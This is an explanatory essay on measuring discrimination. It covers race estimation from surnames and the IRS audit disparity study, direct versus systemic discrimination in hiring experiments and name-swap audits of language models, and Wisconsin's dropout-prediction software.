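Many organizations have no race column at all, partly because of the law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Guessing race from a surname probably needs an exception too. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception for makers of high-risk systems such as hiring software. They may process this data if detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it and no other data, including synthetic data, would work. They must not pass the data on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

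The United States has no general rule of this kind. Regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race, but mortgage lenders must ask and report it. A 2021 executive order required federal agencies to look for racial disparities in their programs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race.

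Collecting data on race can endanger individuals and communities (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022). Researchers who need to compare groups but have no race column therefore often estimate the probability that each person belongs to a group.

### Estimating race from a surname and a neighborhood

The usual method applies Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as evidence comes in. In an invented example, a city has 20,000 Black residents and 80,000 others, so a resident chosen at random has a 20% chance of being Black.

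1. One percent of Black residents (200 people) and 0.25% of the others (also 200) have a certain surname. Someone with that name has a 50% chance of being Black.
2. Five percent of Black residents (1,000 people) and 1.25% of the others (also 1,000) live in a certain neighborhood. Someone who lives there has a 50% chance of being Black.
3. To combine the two, multiply. The expected number of Black residents with both the name and the address is 20,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 10. For the others it is 80,000 × 0.0025 × 0.0125 = 2.5.
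4. Someone with both has a 10/12.5 = 80% chance of being Black.

Step 3 assumes that, among people of the same race, the surname is equally common in every neighborhood. If a large non-Black family with that name lives in this neighborhood, so that ten non-Black residents have it instead of 2.5, the true chance that a resident with the name is Black is 10/20 = 50%.

Estimating a disparity is tricky even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have an 80% chance of being Black and another 1,000 each have a 20% chance. The tax agency audits 36 people in the first set and 14 in the second. There are two natural ways to estimate the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers.

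- The probabilistic estimate splits each person's audit according to the probabilities, so an audit in the first set counts as 0.8 of an audit of a Black taxpayer. This gives 3.2% for Black taxpayers, 1.8% for the others and a gap of 1.3 points.
- The linear estimate draws a straight line through the two audit rates, 3.6% and 1.4%, and extends it to people who are certainly Black and certainly not. The gap is 2.2/0.6 = 3.7 points.

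Now suppose the agency audited 4% of Black taxpayers and 2% of the others in the first set, and 3% and 1% in the second. The true audit rates are 3.8% for Black taxpayers and 1.2% for the others, a gap of 2.6 points, between the two estimates. The probabilistic estimate is too low because it assumes that people with the same name and address face the same audit risk whatever their race. The linear estimate is too high because it attributes the whole difference between the two sets to race, although non-Black people are also audited more often in the first set than in the second.

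In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) proved that the two estimates bracket the true gap whenever both of these leftover associations are positive. If both are negative, the bounds swap. Bounds calculated without assuming either sign were too wide to show even which group the IRS audits more often.

### The US tax audit study

Elzayn and colleagues had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. To check these probabilities, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where voters state their race. The probabilities were roughly right, though somewhat too low for people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment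 to low- and middle-income workers. The method requires audits to be positively associated with being Black among people with the same estimated probability, and with the estimated probability among people of the same race. Both associations were positive, among taxpayers overall and among EITC claimants.

The probabilistic method gives estimated IRS audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear method gives a gap of 1.34 points. These estimates imply that Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Because there are so many returns, chance adds only about 0.01 points of uncertainty, so nearly all of the range comes from not knowing people's race.

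The estimate has other weaknesses. Registered voters in one state may not resemble taxpayers everywhere, although matches in six other states gave similar results. The method counts Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black, as the name data it uses does. For people who did not claim the EITC, the check could not confirm that the linear estimate was an upper limit. A separate study of people in tax-subsidized apartments also found the disparity.

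The gap in audit rates was mostly among EITC claimants, whom the IRS audits more than four times as often as other taxpayers. In the main breakdown, Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming the credit explained about a fifth of the overall gap, and differences in audit rates between Black and non-Black claimants explained 70% to 73%. Other reasonable breakdowns put the second share between 32% and 83%, so the exact split is uncertain. Among unmarried claimants with dependents, the audit rate was more than 4 percentage points higher for Black men than for other men. The gaps among unmarried women and married couples were smaller. A comparison by race alone would have missed these differences by sex and marital status.

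### What the audit software looks for

The IRS selects most EITC audits automatically, without using race as an input. At every level of underpaid tax, it audited Black claimants more often than others, so differences in cheating do not explain the gap.

To find the cause, the researchers needed to know what unaudited people owed. Every year the IRS audits a random sample of returns almost line by line, and the researchers had data from nearly 72,000 of these audits. They used the EITC returns among them to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit, keeping the number of audits the same.

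| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A model that looks for wrongly claimed credits comes close to the real gap. A model that looks for all unpaid tax reverses it.

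The two targets lead auditors to different mistakes. The largest overclaims of credits usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Such errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, perhaps partly because Black Americans are less likely to be married and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest unpaid sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and few of them are Black.

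As with the hospital software that predicted cost, the developers' choice of target produced most of the disparity, and a fairness metric based on that target would have hidden it. The evidence here is less direct because the IRS keeps its selection method secret, so the researchers had to infer its effect from their own models. The disparity under the actual selection is somewhat larger than differences in overclaiming would justify, which suggests that the prediction model adds to it.

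The IRS had reasons for its choice. By official estimates, about a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and reports on these payments led Congress and government auditors to press for more EITC audits, according to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). Audits by mail are also cheap. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Changing the target would add about $310 to the cost of the average audit, but in the simulations it would find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax. The government would not collect all of that, and the IRS might lack the staff for these audits. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the number of examiners who conduct audits in person fell by 25% to 40% between 2010 and 2019.

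In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial review had confirmed the disparity, as CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reported. The IRS then changed how its risk scores use information about where children live and began testing two new selection models. In May 2025 the Treasury's inspector general for tax reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* that the agency was auditing fewer EITC claimants but did not yet have results from these changes and tests.

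Estimating race is more controversial when companies do it. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues describe a dispute between advocates who want companies to infer race to find discrimination and skeptics who object that the inferences are inaccurate and may encourage small adjustments where bigger changes are needed. The tax study supports the advocates, at least for large datasets, because it needed only group rates. Someone who used an 80% probability to decide how to treat individuals would be wrong about their race a fifth of the time.

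### Measuring inequality without groups

A company that neither records nor estimates race can still measure how unequal its results are overall, for example with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The coefficient is the average difference between two people's amounts divided by twice the average amount. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

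The Gini coefficient can completely miss gaps between groups. Suppose two people in group A have 10 and 20 followers, and two in group B have 30 and 40. The coefficient is 0.25, and the group averages are 15 and 35. If the person with 20 followers and the person with 40 swap counts, both averages become 25, but the coefficient stays at 0.25. If each group instead splits its followers evenly among its members, the coefficient falls to 0.20, but the gap between the group averages remains 20.

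In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) studied whether the two kinds of inequality move together in practice. They used 269 million tweets that about 174,600 US users posted in 2021. Other researchers had already matched the accounts to public voter records from a data vendor. For each day, Ghosh and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient of likes and retweets and the share that went to the top 1% of users. They compared these with two measures of the gaps between groups: how far groups were from the overall average, and how far the worst-off group was behind the best-off one.

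Days with more overall inequality tended to have larger average gaps by age, sex and race. The rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures always rise and fall together, reached 0.61 for single attributes and 0.78 for pairs such as race and sex. The correlations with the worst-case gap were weaker, and there was almost no correlation for political views.

The weak link in the worst case is a serious limitation because an audit is usually meant to protect the group furthest behind. The results also come from one platform over one year, and nobody tested whether changing the ranking software to reduce overall inequality would narrow the gaps. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the measures as a rough substitute where group data is missing. But they needed group data to test the substitute, so a company without any cannot tell whether the same correlation holds for its own users.

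## Can discrimination in one decision be separated from disadvantage built up elsewhere?

The software that sent more Black taxpayers to audit did not use race, so changing only a taxpayer's race would not have changed the result. Economists have usually defined discrimination by this kind of test, asking whether a decision-maker treats two people differently when they differ only in race or sex. Sociologists object that people seldom differ only in race or sex, partly because others have already treated them differently. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) combine the two views. They treat discrimination in one decision and disadvantage carried over from other decisions as parts of a single total, and they designed an experiment that measures each part.

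### A neutral rule at Duke Power

Duke Power, a US electricity company, required a high school diploma for transfers to other jobs within the company. The rule was the same for Black and white workers, but Black workers who could do the jobs were less likely to have a diploma, partly because of discrimination in schools. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found the rule discriminatory, noting that a diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work.

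Bohren and colleagues use the case in a December 2023 working paper to explain why controlling for every recorded characteristic can hide inequality. In a hypothetical company, 100 white and 100 Black employees could all do the better job, and the company transfers half of those with diplomas.

| | White employees | Black employees |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job | 100 | 100 |
| Have a diploma | 60 | 30 |
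| Transferred | 30 | 15 |
| Transfer rate among diploma holders | 50% | 50% |
| Transfer rate among everyone able to do the job | 30% | 15% |

An analyst who compares Black and white employees with the same education will find no gap. This correctly describes how the company applies its rule, but a capable Black employee still has half the chance that a capable white employee has. Economists call education a "bad control" here because discrimination has already affected it.

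The same problem arises in mortgage studies. Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* describes a study by three Federal Reserve economists, who compared applicants with similar credit scores and debts in 2018 and 2019 and found much less discrimination by lenders than a study of 1990 applications had. The journalist Michael Hobbes joked that racism vanishes once researchers remove the effects of every other racist system. The economists' comparison is useful because fair-lending law forbids lenders to treat similar applicants differently. But Black borrowers tend to pay more for car loans and receive less money from their parents, and both can affect the credit scores and debts that the economists held constant.

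US law recognizes both ideas. A disparate treatment claim usually requires proof that someone intended to discriminate. Disparate impact, the doctrine that grew out of *Griggs*, covers neutral rules that produce a gap between groups and lack a substantial legitimate justification.

### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Direct discrimination is treating people differently because of their group membership when their other characteristics are the same. Let A(g, s) be the decision about a person in group g with recorded characteristics s, such as schooling and work experience. Direct discrimination occurs when A(white, s) and A(Black, s) differ for the same s.

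Total discrimination is the average gap between equally qualified members of two groups. Bohren and colleagues call the standard for "equally qualified" the reference qualification. It could be ability to do the job, as in *Griggs*, or the résumé someone had before looking for a first job.

Systemic discrimination is total discrimination minus direct discrimination. It arises when equally qualified people have different characteristics because someone treated them unequally earlier or elsewhere. A manager can therefore apply the same standard to everyone and still pass on previous employers' discrimination.

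Suppose hiring managers give three sets of résumés scores out of 10, and every applicant had the same education and skills before looking for a first job.

| Set | Names | Work experience | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | What white applicants typically have | 6.0 |
| B | Black | Same as A | 5.9 |
| C | Black | What earlier discrimination left Black applicants with | 5.5 |

Total discrimination is A − C = 0.5. Sets A and B differ only in the names, so the direct part is A − B = 0.1. Sets B and C differ only in experience, so the systemic part is B − C = 0.4. Most studies of hiring discrimination use only sets A and B, so they would detect a fifth of the total.

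The split also depends on whether the researcher changes the names or the experience first. Suppose a set D combines white names with the weaker experience of set C, and managers rate it 5.7. The researcher could then measure direct discrimination as D − C = 0.2 and systemic discrimination as A − D = 0.3. The total is still 0.5. The two splits differ because weaker experience lowers a Black applicant's rating by 0.4 points and a white applicant's by 0.3. Bohren and colleagues accept either order, or the average of the two.

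### Equally qualified by what standard?

Bohren and colleagues' October 2024 draft illustrates the choice of reference qualification with an invented clinic. A nurse writes up each patient's history, and a doctor uses the file to decide whether to recommend a bowel cancer test. Three economists in the example study whether the doctor's recommendations discriminate by race.

1. One gives the doctor identical files for Black and white patients. White patients are slightly less likely to get a recommendation.
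2. Another has patients tell identical histories to the nurse, who then writes the files. White patients are now slightly more likely to get a recommendation, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious terms.
3. The last one tests a random sample of patients and compares those with the same cancer status. White patients are much more likely to get a recommendation, because Black patients less often know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer.

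All three results can be true of the same clinic. The doctor seems to know that the nurse's notes are slanted and partly corrects for this, so the economist who looks only at the doctor's decisions finds discrimination against white patients.

Auditors make the same choice when they pick a fairness metric, usually without stating it. Equalized odds compares people with the same recorded outcome, and so uses that outcome as the reference qualification. By that standard, the college that accepted 80% of the qualified applicants in each group did not discriminate. If the auditor instead assumes that the two groups were equally able when they started school, the whole 21-point gap in acceptance rates counts as systemic discrimination.

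If a researcher moves the starting point back to birth and treats everyone as equally qualified then, every later difference between groups counts as discrimination, even differences that unequal treatment did not cause. Bohren and colleagues describe an open debate about preferences. If a woman chooses a job with flexible hours because people raised her to expect to look after children, some researchers would count the resulting pay gap as discrimination and others would not. Researchers cannot settle this with data, but if they state the reference qualification they used, readers can see which position the estimate is based on.

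### Unequal records and unequal skills

Systemic discrimination can be informational, meaning that equally able people have unequally good records. One form is signal inflation, in which one group's records look better than they should. For example, Black defendants are less likely to have a clean criminal record than white defendants who pose the same risk of pretrial misconduct, partly because police stop and charge Black people more often. A judge who knew the size of the difference could correct for it.

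Another form, differential screening, occurs when records give a decision-maker less information about one group than about another. Correcting a known bias does not help here, because the information is missing. In an online experiment in the 2024 draft, recruiters saw workers' test scores and chose whom to hire. They hired 64% of the men and 36% of the women, although men and women had performed equally well. Each of 501 hiring managers then considered one worker, and saw the score only if the recruiter had hired that worker.

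| | Gap in hiring rate, men minus women | Direct part | Systemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring workers | 24 points | 15 points | 9 points |
| Lower-scoring workers | 3 points | 7 points | −4 points |

Hiding scores hurt women who had scored well and may have helped those who had scored badly, though the second effect was small enough to be due to chance. An average over all the women would have understated the loss to the highest scorers.

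The other source, which Bohren and colleagues call technological, is unequal treatment that changes people's ability. People whom employers turn away get less training and may become less productive than they would have been. Expecting discrimination can have the same effect. In one experiment in the 2023 working paper, participants who knew that one company would underpay their group put in less effort, so a second company that paid everyone by the same rule also paid them less.

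The right remedy depends on where the disadvantage arises. Better records would help a worker whose skills an employer overlooks, but a worker who never received training needs the training. A quota that only changes whom managers choose may have no effect after it ends, while one that gives people a reason to develop skills can have lasting effects. After France required chess teams to include a minimum number of women, female players' performance improved across the country.

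### The iterated audit

Economists measure direct discrimination with audit studies, also called correspondence studies, in which they send employers made-up applications that differ only in the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago and found that white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications for graduate jobs across the United States. For management jobs, callbacks for Black men, Black women, white women and Hispanic men were 18% to 28% lower than for white men with otherwise identical applications.

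An iterated audit adds résumés like those in set C. In the 2023 working paper, 208 hiring managers rated résumés for entry-level jobs. The researchers based the applicants' experience on an earlier audit by the sociologist Devah Pager, in which employers moved 34% of white applicants and 14% of equally qualified Black applicants to the next stage. Two of the six résumés in sets A and B listed an entry-level job, compared with one of the six in set C.

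Total discrimination was 0.46 points on a 10-point scale, or 19% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied). The direct part was estimated at 0.08 points and the systemic part at 0.39, each with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The total is better supported than this split, because the direct part could have been as large as the whole total and the systemic part was only marginally significant.

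The managers in this experiment knew about Pager's results, and so knew that discrimination had probably caused the differences in experience, but they still marked down applicants with less experience. An online experiment in the same paper tested this more directly. Participants used a score to predict how many puzzles a worker had solved. The researchers had raised the scores of one randomly assigned group and lowered those of another. Participants who knew about the bias corrected only part of it. Other participants, who saw those predictions instead of the scores, made no significant correction. Telling decision-makers about past discrimination therefore looks like a weak remedy.

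### Two rounds of job applications

The 2024 draft and the published article replace these experiments with two new field experiments. In the first, the researchers sent applications to five national car-parts and car-sales companies, choosing this industry because Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, had found the largest racial gap in callbacks there. (Bohren and colleagues class that study, despite its title, as a measure of direct discrimination, since its fictitious applicants differed only in their names.) Half of the new applications listed a previous job in the industry.

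| Callback rate | White-sounding names | Black-sounding names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| Some experience | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An ordinary audit of experienced applicants would find a gap of only 4 points. But fewer Black applicants would have gained that experience, because employers called them back about half as often when they were starting out. To estimate how many fewer, the researchers counted local openings (the median city had eight) and asked 107 hiring managers in the industry how often a callback leads to a job offer. The answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it. By the draft's estimate, direct discrimination in the second round of hiring accounts for only about half of the total in a city with the median number of openings.

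A rough calculation shows how the parts combine, assuming that everyone applies for all eight openings in each round and that employers decide independently.

1. A white applicant without experience has a 0.256 × 0.55 = 14% chance of an offer from each employer, and so a 1 − 0.86⁸ = 70% chance of at least one offer. For a Black applicant the chance is 45%.
2. In the second round, 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants therefore have experience. Repeating the calculation with the rates for each group gives an 82% chance of an offer for the average white applicant and 62% for the average Black applicant, a gap of 20 points.
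3. If Black applicants had as much experience as white ones, but employers kept treating them as they do now, 71% would get an offer. The systemic part is 71 − 62 = 9 points, or nearly half.
4. If employers instead treated Black applicants as they treat white ones, but the applicants' experience stayed the same, 78% would get an offer. The systemic part is then 82 − 78 = 4 points, or a fifth.

Both splits are legitimate. They differ because experience doubled the callback rate for Black-sounding names but raised it by only a fifth for white-sounding ones. That pattern is uncertain because it was only marginally significant in this experiment, and Bertrand and Mullainathan had found twenty years earlier that a better résumé helped white-sounding names more. The total is again the safer number, and it is far larger than the gap an ordinary audit would report.

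The size of the systemic part also depends on the job market. The groups remain similar where openings are so few that hardly anyone gains experience, or so many that almost everyone eventually finds a first job. Inherited disadvantage is greatest between these two cases, and the draft suggests that reducing discrimination in first jobs would do the most good there. The industry was an extreme choice, so the share of one half is not an estimate for employers in general.

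### Letters of recommendation

The second field experiment concerned women applying for jobs in science and engineering. Earlier studies had found that people describe equally good male and female candidates differently in recommendation letters. Bohren and colleagues had ChatGPT write letters based on identical résumés under men's and women's names. One letter said that Matthew "independently spearheaded" projects, while another said that Emily "reliably developed and maintained" software.

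They then asked 296 hiring managers how likely they would be to move candidates to the next stage and what hourly wage they would expect to pay. Set A had men's names and the letters written for men. Set B had the same letters with the names and pronouns changed to women's. Set C had women's names and the letters written for women.

| Gap in favor of men, as a share of a standard deviation | Likelihood of advancing | Expected wage |
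|---|---|---|
| Total (A − C) | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Direct (A − B) | About 2% | About −11% |
| Systemic (B − C) | 26.6% | 42.7% |

Managers given the same letter did not favor men, and the small difference in wages favored women. Letters written for women lowered both ratings. The researchers also used the usual statistical approach of scoring the letters on traits such as leadership and ability and controlling for the scores. This explained almost none of the gap, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that the language of the letters did not matter.

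The experiment is better evidence of the effect of gendered letters than of how common they are. The researchers first checked that a small set of ChatGPT letters had the gender differences earlier studies had described, then asked for more in the same style. Letters written by people may differ less by gender, or in other ways.

### What name-swap audits of language models measure

Employers can now use language models to screen résumés, and researchers have adapted the audit study to test these models by giving them the same résumé under different names and comparing their decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models for racial bias, with 24,024 pairs of résumés for each, and found only one that favored white-sounding names. That model also favored men. According to *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test by Jiafu An and colleagues using about 361,000 résumés found gaps whose direction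 varied. *AgentFairBench* also reports that Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that telling a model not to discriminate reduces the gaps in simplified tests but stops working once the prompt includes realistic detail about the job.

Small changes in the test can matter as much as the names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran repeated such tests for hiring, lending and medical triage. They found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects about as large as the differences between groups.

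Even a perfect name-swap audit measures only A − B, the direct part. If a model gives set A an average rating of 6.0, set B 6.2 and set C 5.7, an auditor who swaps names will report a 0.2-point advantage for Black applicants. But real Black applicants look more like set C, and they score 0.3 points below equally qualified white applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports good news about how models respond to names, but it doesn't show that equally able applicants have equal chances.

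Adding set C to these audits would take little effort, since a model can rate thousands of résumés in a day. Deciding what set C should contain is harder, because someone has to measure how earlier employers, schools and letter writers treated each group. Language models complicate this by producing some of the material. In the recommendation experiment, a chatbot wrote the letters that lowered women's ratings, and a name-swap test of the software that reads the letters would not have detected this. Many employers may also use the same screening software, which *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies.

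Looking only at the final outcome can also hide disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An audit of the separate stages found five disparities. For example, women were shortlisted at 0.79 times the rate of men for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 times the rate of men for full-time jobs. New York City's law on hiring software requires only a comparison of overall rates, which would have missed these disparities.

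### Can race or sex change while everything else stays the same?

Audits assume that a researcher can change an applicant's race or sex without changing anything else. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) that this rests on a mistake about what sex and race are. A causal model treats sex as a trait that comes first and then affects people's education, work and pay. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society.

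In a country where people expect mothers to leave work and care for their children, an employer who reads that an applicant is a woman also infers something about her likely career. If a researcher imagines a woman without these expectations attached, the word "woman" on her application would no longer mean the same thing to that employer, who might then have no reason to discriminate. On this view, there is no clear answer to how an employer would treat the same person if she were a man.

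One reply is that the experiment changes only what the employer believes about an applicant, which a researcher can do by changing the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan describe their method as manipulating perceived race. Whatever race is, a 50% difference in callbacks shows that employers respond to the names. The reply works, but a name can also suggest class or age. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were judging class, though others still dispute what names signal. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge this problem and set it aside.

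The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered another reply in 2016, treating race as a bundle of components such as skin color, dialect, neighborhood and name. Researchers cannot change the whole bundle, but they can change some components and measure the effect of each. This makes the experiments easier to interpret, but each result applies to only one component, so a model that ignores names might still respond to dialect. The study of pain management cites evidence that language models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and that applicants' writing can reveal their group even with the names removed.

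The objection has more force against the split between direct and systemic discrimination. Suppose an employer marks down graduates of historically Black colleges, whatever their race. An audit that changed only the applicant's name would find no direct discrimination, so Bohren and colleagues would classify the resulting gap as systemic. They would do so even if the employer had chosen the rule to keep Black applicants out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could reasonably answer that marking down those colleges is itself a way of discriminating by race, since the college is part of how the employer recognizes an applicant as Black.

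Their argument is much less of a problem for the total gap. Equally able Black applicants get fewer offers, and the gap is the same size whether the college counts as part of an applicant's race or as something separate. A researcher still has to defend the standard of "equally able". But an auditor can report the total, then the separate effects of the name, the dialect and the college, and show where applicants lose out without first settling what race is.

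## Should inequality be measured in places and institutions instead of individuals?

In 2011 Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million to send directly to school districts struggling to get students through high school. Governor Scott Walker's budget left the money out and cut state funding for public schools by nearly $800 million. The department then turned to software that scored individual students, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), and began piloting it in 2012. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, describes this history in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*.

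Wisconsin had planned to look for school districts in need but ended up looking for individual children in need. Researchers have since used the state's records to compare the two approaches.

### How Wisconsin scored its students

DEWS estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. It used more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, race, sex, family income and the make-up of the student's school. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, scores ran from 0 to 100, with a margin of error that was usually about 3 points. Students were at high risk if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, at low risk if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and at moderate risk otherwise. With a 3-point margin, a score of 70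 meant high risk, 77 moderate and 85 low.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth graders with their later graduation records. For 1,000 students, its figures are roughly as follows.

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 77 (70%) | 33 |
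| Moderate risk | 60 | 50 (83%) | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 805 (97%) | 25 |

High-risk students were about ten times as likely as low-risk students not to graduate on time. But more than a third of the students who didn't graduate on time were labeled low-risk, because that group was so large.

### Why two accounts of the software differ

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time, while Perdomo and colleagues concluded that it sorted students accurately. Both conclusions fit the table, in which 77 of the 110 high-risk students graduated. The Markup counted such graduates as false alarms, but the high-risk label meant only that a student's estimated chance of graduating on time was below 78.5%, and a student with a 70% chance will probably do so. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether the scores put students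 in the right order, which a counselor with time for only some of them needs to know.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the school does with it. An unnecessary offer of tutoring does little damage, but middle schools in Racine used the scores to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" program, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom.

The two accounts also seem to disagree about race. The Markup found that the warnings were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were closer to the truth for non-white students. Among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating on time, white students scored about 35 and non-white students about 60, so a counselor who started with the lowest-scoring students would reach the white students first.

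Both findings can be true because they are based on different ways of counting errors, as ProPublica's and Northpointe's were with COMPAS. If fewer students in one group graduate, the software flags more of that group, including more who would have graduated, even if its warnings are equally reliable for both groups. Black students can therefore receive more undeserved warnings and still wait longer for help than white students at the same risk.

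### Did the label help or harm?

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the high-risk label with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 got the high-risk label, while one at 78.6 got the moderate label. Such students are otherwise very similar, so any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off probably comes from the label and whatever help followed it.

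Among 1,888 students within one point of the cut-off, the label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points. The estimate fell to 2.4 points when the researchers included students within two points of the cut-off, and it was about zero for girls, though that group was small.

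An effect of zero and an effect of 10 points both fit the data, so The Markup went too far when it wrote that the study had found no effect. The estimate is also little evidence about the students with the lowest scores, who were far from the cut-off.

Schools may have had little idea what to do with the labels. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. About a third of districts did not regularly log in to see the scores. Elsewhere, in a federal trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

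Some education researchers object to such scores even when they are accurate. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argue that educational software can reproduce injustice even if it performs equally well for every group. Comparing error rates does not show whether the prediction is worth making or whom it harms when it works as intended. On this view, a correct high-risk label can still do damage if it leads a teacher to expect less of a student. Kennise Perry, who attended Milwaukee's public schools, said of the high-risk list, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them."

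The Wisconsin data are a partial check on this claim. If the label had badly discouraged students, graduation rates should have dropped at the cut-off, and a drop of more than 2 points is unlikely. The benefit of extra help could still have offset a smaller harm, and graduation records don't measure humiliation. The students' testimony is the best evidence of humiliation, but it comes from a few interviews.

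Abigail Swetz, a spokesperson for the education department, defended the software by calling its scores "math that reflects our systems" and saying that the education system was systemically racist. If so, the state could have examined the schools directly. Mia Townsend, a former Milwaukee student, suggested this in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), saying that officials should use the data to improve "higher-risk" areas instead of labeling children. In October 2023 the department took the scores offline while it considered the system's future.

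### School data did nearly as well

Perdomo and colleagues tested a version of Townsend's idea. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as its size, spending, average test scores and local incomes. They looked at the 11% of students whom each model rated least likely to graduate, the same share that DEWS labeled high risk. Of these students, 61% of those chosen by the full model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen by the school and district model.

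The researchers argue that this difference does not matter for deciding whom to help. Suppose tutoring raises any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. Tutoring 100 students from either group then produces five more graduates, so the state gains nothing by collecting individual records.

The argument depends on tutoring having the same effect at every level of risk. If tutoring instead prevents one in eight failures, it would prevent about five of the 39 that would otherwise occur in the full model's group and four of the 32 in the other group. The full model would then be about a fifth more effective. The regression discontinuity estimate does not show which assumption is right, because it applies only to students near the cut-off.

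School data worked so well because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race. Suppose two schools have 100 students each, 40 of the 200 will not finish, and the state can help 100 students. If all 40 attend one school, helping everyone there reaches all of them. If each school has 20, helping one school reaches only half. With perfect predictions for each student, the state could reach all 40 in both cases, but this improves on choosing a school only in the second.

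Wisconsin resembles the segregated case. In most schools, even the full model predicted about the same chance of graduating for nearly every student. Five of the more than 500 schools accounted for 10% of all students who left without a diploma. More than two thirds of the students at those five schools were Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualified for free or cheap school meals.

A state can target schools when children first enroll, without waiting for test scores and suspensions, and can spend the money on things that can't be given to one student alone, such as smaller classes. Targeting schools also avoids a legal problem. García Mathewson explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that US civil rights law lets governments treat people differently by race only in narrow ways that serve a compelling purpose, which is hard to show for software with no proven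 benefit. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, told García Mathewson that schools could protect civil rights, fairness and privacy together by using aggregate data where it serves the purpose.

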